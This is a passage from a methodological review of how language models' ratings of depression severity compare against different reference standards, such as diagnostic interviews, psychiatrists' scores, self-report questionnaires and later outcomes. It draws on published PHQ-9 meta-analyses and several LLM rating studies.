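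That test requires the same people to rate all the items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by repeatedly drawing a few human ratings per item and replacing one with the model's. The model passes if disagreement grows by no more than a set margin, 10% by default. For example, if agreement among humans is 0.70, it may fall to 0.67 with the model's ratings included. In tests of 18 models on 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt.

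Passing means that the model's ratings agree with these raters' ratings, which may be wrong. A model that shares the raters' misconceptions is more likely to pass. In Narayanan's data, a model could pass against the experts but fail against the crowd workers.

Showing that a model is more accurate than its raters requires a further assumption. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, start from the fact that two annotators who are both right must agree. Agreement therefore limits how accurate annotators can be on average:

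$$\text{average accuracy} \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(\text{annotators } i \text{ and } j \text{ agree})}$$

If each pair among three annotators agrees on 80% of patients, their average accuracy is at most 93%. This calculation includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. A model that matches the majority label for 96% of a large sample would be more accurate than the average annotator, but only if, when the majority is wrong, the model is more likely to be right than to repeat the mistake. Nobody can check this condition without knowing the correct labels, and it can fail if the model and the annotators make the same errors.

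### Later outcomes

Ratings can be checked against an outside criterion, such as a relapse or a return to work, without treating any rating as correct. Xu and colleagues cite a precedent from 1970, when Lewis Goldberg found that a simple statistical model trained to mimic experts' predictions could predict better than the experts. Measuring agreement with the experts could not have shown this, because their own predictions would have been the standard and the model could not have outscored them.

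The outcome does not have to be a precise measure of severity. If it is related to the ratings only through severity, then

$$\frac{r_{\text{model, outcome}}}{r_{\text{clinician, outcome}}} = \frac{r_{\text{model, severity}}}{r_{\text{clinician, severity}}}$$

Chance events that affect the outcome lower the model's and the clinician's correlations with it by the same factor, so the comparison remains fair. Suppose the model's ratings correlate at 0.32 with days of sick leave over the next year, and the clinician's at 0.28. The model's correlation with severity is then about 14% higher than the clinician's. Establishing such a small difference would take a few thousand patients if the two sets of ratings correlated at about 0.7.

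Treatment can violate the assumption. A clinician who rates a patient as severely ill may prescribe more treatment, and if it works, the high rating will look like a mistake. Hospital admission has the opposite problem when the same clinician decides on it, because the rating then helps cause the outcome it is supposed to predict. Researchers can reduce both problems by keeping the study ratings from the treating clinician and having someone else record the outcome.

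## The same ratings judged against different reference standards

The same ratings can look accurate against one reference standard and inaccurate against another, both in theory and in published data. The PHQ-9 is a good first example because its items and usual threshold stay the same whatever researchers compare it with.

### One questionnaire and three kinds of interview

Researchers usually test the PHQ-9 against a diagnostic interview. In a semi-structured interview, such as the SCID, an experienced clinician asks standard questions, follows up on unclear answers, and judges whether each symptom is present. In a fully structured interview, such as the CIDI, the interviewer reads a script word for word and needs no clinical training. If a new mother says she sleeps badly, a clinician can ask whether the baby wakes her, but a lay interviewer can only follow the script. The MINI is a very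 short, fully structured interview that its developers describe as overinclusive.

*Accuracy of Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) for screening to detect major depression* (Levis, Benedetti and Thombs, 2019) pooled individual data from 17,357 people in 58 studies. The table gives the results for a threshold of 10.

| Reference standard | Studies | People | With major depression | Sensitivity | Specificity |
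|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-structured interview | 29 | 6,725 | 14% | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Fully structured interview | 14 | 7,680 | 11% | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| MINI | 15 | 2,952 | 19% | 0.77 | 0.87 |

A language model that predicted everyone's PHQ-9 score perfectly would therefore seem to find 88% of depressed people in one group of studies and 70% in another.

A few wrong labels are enough to produce a gap of this size. Suppose a fully structured interview labels 110 of 1,000 people as depressed, but a clinician would say that 27 of them are not. The interview would then have mislabelled about 3% of the people without depression. If the PHQ-9 flags 88% of the 83 real cases and 15% of the other 27, it flags 77 of the 110, or 70%. Levis and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, because they had found earlier that, compared with semi-structured interviews, fully structured interviews diagnose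 depression in more people with few symptoms and in fewer people with many symptoms.

*Major depression classification based on different diagnostic interviews* (Wu, Levis and colleagues, 2020) says that the CIDI and the MINI tend to "misclassify" depression compared with the SCID. This wording assumes that the SCID is right. Some evidence supports that assumption. Levis and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.74 for repeated SCID interviews and 0.52 for repeated CIDI interviews, but each figure comes from 60 people or fewer.

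The type of interview may not explain the whole gap, because the pooled studies also recruited different people. The 95% interval for the difference between semi-structured and fully structured interviews is also wide, from 4 to 36 percentage points. However, the gap persisted when *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) extended the analysis to 100 studies and 44,503 people. Sensitivity against semi-structured interviews was 0.85. Across thresholds from 5 to 15, it was typically 21 percentage points higher than against fully structured interviews.

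Who ran the study may also matter. *Are there researcher allegiance effects in diagnostic validation studies of the PHQ-9?* (Manea, Boehnke and colleagues, 2017) compared studies linked to the questionnaire's developers or its funder, Pfizer, with independent ones. The diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive screen among depressed people divided by the odds among everyone else, was 49 in the linked studies and 25 in the independent ones. But all five linked studies used the SCID, while the independent ones used a mixture of interviews. The figures from Levis and colleagues correspond to odds ratios of about 42 for semi-structured interviews and 12 for fully structured ones, so part of the difference between linked and independent studies may come from the choice of reference standard.

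Isolating the effect of the label requires applying two labels to the same patients. *Utility and limitations of PHQ-9 in a clinic specializing in psychiatric care* (Inoue, Tanaka and colleagues, 2012) did this with 153 new patients at a Japanese university hospital. The PHQ-9 flagged 99 of them. A psychiatrist who had not seen the questionnaires found a current depressive episode in 47 of the 99, so 47% of the positive screens were correct. Nine of the 47 had bipolar disorder, which rules out a diagnosis of major depressive disorder. With major depressive disorder as the label, 38% of the same positive screens were correct.

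In this clinic, the choice of patients affected specificity more than the choice of label did. Specificity was 0.50 for a depressive episode and 0.46 for major depressive disorder, both far below the 0.85 that Levis and colleagues found outside psychiatric settings. Many of the false positives had another disorder that can involve low mood, such as schizophrenia, panic disorder or an eating disorder.

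### Three psychiatrists and 77 clinical notes

The Johns Hopkins study by Li and colleagues shows the same effect with language models. It used notes on patients with major depression whom psychiatrists had seen on wards, in outpatient clinics, in day hospitals or on consultations elsewhere in the hospital. Three psychiatrists practised rating 70 notes using a version of the CGI-S with more detailed instructions for depression. They discussed the ten notes on which any two of them differed by 2 points or more, then independently rated 77 new notes.

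GPT-4o and Llama 4 received the same notes and a prompt based on the same instructions. Li and colleagues had revised the prompt after the practice round to prioritize the patient's current state, because phrases such as "depressed for several weeks but now improving" had caused problems.

The weighted kappa between each pair of psychiatrists was 0.77 or 0.78. The next table shows how closely the models agreed with different labels derived from the psychiatrists' scores.

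| Reference standard | Notes | GPT-4o | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One psychiatrist | 77 | 0.70–0.83 | 0.50–0.68 |
| Average of the three, rounded up | 77 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Score that all three gave | 22 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Score that at least two gave | 68 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

(The GPT-4o range in the first row includes a second prompt with six example notes, which did not improve the ratings. The other rows are for the prompt without examples.)

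The fair benchmark for GPT-4o's 0.85 is a fourth psychiatrist's agreement with the same average, not the 0.77 to 0.78 between individuals. If kappa is treated as a reliability, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average a reliability of 0.91. A fourth psychiatrist as reliable as the others should then reach

$$\sqrt{0.775 \times 0.91} = 0.84$$

GPT-4o therefore did about as well as one more psychiatrist would have. Its agreement with individual psychiatrists supports this conclusion, since it ranged from below 0.77 to above it. The calculation is approximate, because kappa behaves like a reliability coefficient only when it penalises disagreements by the square of their size, and Li and colleagues do not state their weights. They acknowledge that comparing the model with an average may inflate its kappa.

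The 0.88 on unanimous notes has no human benchmark. All three psychiatrists gave the same score on only 22 notes. These were probably the easiest to rate, so a fourth psychiatrist would probably also have done better on them than on the other notes.

GPT-4o's lower kappa on the majority notes (0.79, against 0.85 on the full set) is more puzzling, because this set excludes the nine notes on which all three psychiatrists gave different scores and so should be easier. A majority score leaves out the third opinion, which makes it a less precise label than an average. Rounding may also have contributed. If the psychiatrists gave a note 4, 4 and 5, the majority score is 4, but the average is 4.33, which becomes 5 if every fraction is rounded up. A model that tends to score high will then agree better with the average than with the majority, and GPT-4o scored 22 notes above the rounded average and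 only 9 below it. The difference in kappa could also be due to chance, as the confidence intervals overlap.

Llama 4's results depended even more on the label. Its kappa was 0.68 with one psychiatrist and 0.50 with another, for the same scores on the same notes. The psychiatrists agreed with each other about equally well, so differences in their reliability cannot explain this. Llama 4 may have scored at a level closer to the first psychiatrist's. A study with only one of these psychiatrists could have reported either "substantial" or "moderate" agreement, in Li and colleagues' terms, depending on which one it used.

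The three psychiatrists, who co-wrote the study, did not see the patients. They rated the notes before any comparison with the models, but they knew the study's purpose, and their ratings and the prompt were based on the same rules from the practice round. Li and colleagues had no CGI-S scores from the treating psychiatrists and too few scores on other depression scales to compare.

### Self-report and clinical judgement in the same people

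Three studies compared a model's ratings with both a questionnaire and the judgement of a clinician or expert. *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression* (Ganesan, Eijsbroek and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to rate essays in which people described whether they had been depressed. *Large language models for depression assessment from brief daily diaries* used language models to rate transcripts of video diaries. *Evaluating the Efficacy of AI-Based Interactive Assessments Using Large Language Models* (Jin, Hu and colleagues) used a chatbot to ask the questions of the BDI-FS, a seven-item depression scale, and score people's answers.

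| | Essays | Video diaries | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 209 | 108 | 115 |
| Agreement with self-report | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Agreement with clinician or expert | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Statistic | Correlation | Correlation | Kappa |
| What the clinician or expert had | The same essay | An interview before the diaries | A separate consultation |

The models agreed better with the clinician or expert than with self-report in two of the studies, and better with self-report in the third. Each study used the same people for both comparisons, so differences between samples cannot explain these gaps, but other differences might.

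In the diary study, timing could explain why the models' ratings correlated more strongly with self-reports (0.61, 95% interval 0.43 to 0.75) than with the clinical interview (0.53, 0.35 to 0.68). Participants recorded a diary and filled in a short survey every day for two to three weeks, so the models' ratings and the self-reports covered the same days, while the interview took place at the start. If someone was severely depressed at the interview and recovered in the following week, the correlation with the interview would be lower even if neither the model nor the clinician had made an error. Averaging the daily surveys also removed much of their random error, whereas the interview happened only once. The difference between the two correlations is small enough that it could also be due to chance.

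Agreement can depend as much on what is being compared as on the label. In the diary study, the models' ratings correlated with self-report at 0.61 when comparing different people's averages over weeks, but at 0.45 when comparing one person's good and bad days. A single day's rating contains more random error than an average over weeks, and one person's days usually differ less than two people do.

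The models' diary ratings also helped predict the interview result after the analysis accounted for self-reports, so they must have contained some information about the clinician's judgement that the self-reports lacked. As with the PTSD ratings, though, adding a second imperfect measure to the first often improves prediction.

### Thresholds in the chatbot study

The gap is largest in the study by Jin and colleagues, though thresholds complicate the comparison. The participants were 115 adults who had visited a psychological centre in Zhengzhou, China. A psychiatrist had diagnosed 28 of them with depression. Within 48 hours of that visit, they came back to answer the chatbot's questions in their own words and fill in the PHQ-9.

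Jin and colleagues counted a chatbot score of 3 or more and a PHQ-9 score of 5 or more as positive. They chose the thresholds that best separated the diagnosed participants from the others in the same data. Choosing thresholds this way favours agreement with the diagnosis over agreement between the two scales. However, it did not inflate kappa for the chatbot. At the scale's usual threshold of 4, the published figures give a kappa of 0.80 with the diagnosis, higher than the 0.72 they report.

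The PHQ-9 threshold matters much more. Only eight participants scored 9 or more, so at the usual threshold of 10 the questionnaire would have identified at most seven of the 28 people with depression. The chatbot, with its threshold still at 3, flagged 35 people, so its kappa with the PHQ-9 would have been at most 0.29. Changing the PHQ-9 threshold can therefore lower kappa from 0.43 to less than 0.30, even though the answers are the same.

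A sensitivity of 25% or less is also far below the 88% Levis and colleagues found. Part of the reason is that Jin and colleagues did not invite 12 people with severe depression, for safety reasons. But even moderate depression should usually produce a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, and the median in the depressed group was 6. Either these participants understated their symptoms on the form, or the psychiatrists diagnosed depression in people with fairly mild symptoms. The study's data do not show which explanation is right, so it is unclear whether the PHQ-9 score or the psychiatrist's diagnosis is the better label.

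Some of the gap remains when no thresholds are applied. The chatbot's scores separated people with and without a diagnosis almost perfectly (AUC 0.95), but their rank correlation with PHQ-9 scores was only 0.45. However, most participants without depression scored close to 0 on both scales, and small differences among them lower the rank correlation but hardly affect the AUC. The centre also excluded people with any other primary mental disorder, which probably made the diagnosis easier to predict. Patients with other disorders accounted for many of the false positives in the Japanese clinic.

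The psychiatrists had not read the conversations with the chatbot, so a shared text cannot explain the high agreement with the diagnosis. But participants had just come from a consultation, and some may have repeated to the chatbot what they had discussed with the psychiatrist, which a form with fixed answers would not record. It is also unclear whether the agreement was high because of the language model. The 115 participants did not fill in the BDI-FS on paper, and the paper version might have agreed with the diagnosis just as well. Jin and colleagues asked a separate group of 67 students to complete both versions, but report only which one these students preferred.

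### Readers of the same text

The essay study gives the best evidence on whether models' ratings agree most closely with those of people who read the same text. Ganesan and colleagues used essays by 955 people recruited online, who wrote at least a paragraph about the past two weeks and then completed the PHQ-9. GPT-4 scored the symptoms each essay mentioned and then estimated the rest from those. Two psychology experts rated 209 of the essays using the same instructions. The table shows correlations for these 209 people.

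| | GPT-4 and experts | GPT-4 and self-report | Experts and self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 total | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Depressed mood | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Sleep | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Worthlessness or guilt | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Appetite | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Slowed or restless movement | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

GPT-4 agreed more closely with the experts than with the writers on all nine symptoms. Ganesan and colleagues report that the difference was statistically significant for seven of the symptoms, but not for the total.

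Random error in the questionnaire is unlikely to be the main reason GPT-4's ratings correlated less with self-report (0.70) than with the experts (0.81). The two experts' totals correlated at 0.83, so for random error alone to explain the gap, the questionnaire's reliability would have to be about 0.62. That seems too low for a form that people completed minutes after writing about the same two weeks.

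The results on suicidal thoughts suggest a better explanation. About 40% of the 955 participants reported at least some suicidal thoughts on the questionnaire, but GPT-4 found an explicit mention in fewer than 6% of the essays. Its scores had a correlation of 0.75 with self-report when it found a mention and 0.21 when it had to guess. The experts were missing the same information. If a writer kept suicidal thoughts private and neither the model nor an expert saw any sign of them, the two ratings would agree but both would be wrong.

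Adding more experts would not solve this problem. If the experts' remaining errors are random, the average rating from a very large number of experts would have a correlation of about 0.75 with the questionnaire (0.68 divided by the square root of 0.83), only slightly above GPT-4's 0.70. The rest of the disagreement comes from information missing from the essays, misreadings shared by all the experts and errors in the questionnaire scores.

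GPT-4 looks about as good as an expert whether the reference standard is an expert's rating or self-report. Its correlation with an expert was 0.81, compared with 0.83 between the experts, and its correlation with self-report was 0.70, compared with 0.68 for the experts. Switching from the expert standard to self-report lowered GPT-4's correlation by 0.11 but hardly changed how it compared with a human rater. A study that reports only the model's agreement with a label, without a human rater's agreement with the same label, omits this comparison, which is the more stable result.

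All of these figures are correlations, so they don't measure whether GPT-4's scores are too high or too low. The published item scores imply that the 955 participants had an average PHQ-9 total of about 11.6, while GPT-4 gave them about 6.6. GPT-4 almost never chose "nearly every day". For tiredness, 35% of participants gave that answer, but GPT-4 gave it in only 0.4% of its ratings. Ganesan and colleagues do not report the experts' average, so it is unknown whether the experts also gave lower scores than the participants gave themselves. If they did, GPT-4 would look well calibrated against the experts even though its scores were far below the participants' own.

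Models do not always agree with human readers when those readers differ from self-report, though. On the World Trade Center transcripts, GPT-5 was closer to the participants' questionnaires than the graduate students were. In the essay study, GPT-5 correlated slightly less with self-report than GPT-4 did (0.68 against 0.70), and on individual symptoms the correlation fell by as much as 0.15. Ganesan and colleagues compare GPT-5 only with self-report, so its ratings may have moved closer to the experts' ratings or further from both the experts' ratings and self-report.

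Models may also agree more with each other than with psychiatrists. On the Johns Hopkins notes, Llama 4 had a kappa of 0.79 with GPT-4o but 0.70 with the psychiatrists' average, although the models and psychiatrists used the same text and scoring rules. With 77 notes, this difference is uncertain. If it is real, the two models interpret some of the text in similar ways that differ from the psychiatrists' readings, and a label based on a vote among models would make those shared interpretations look accurate.
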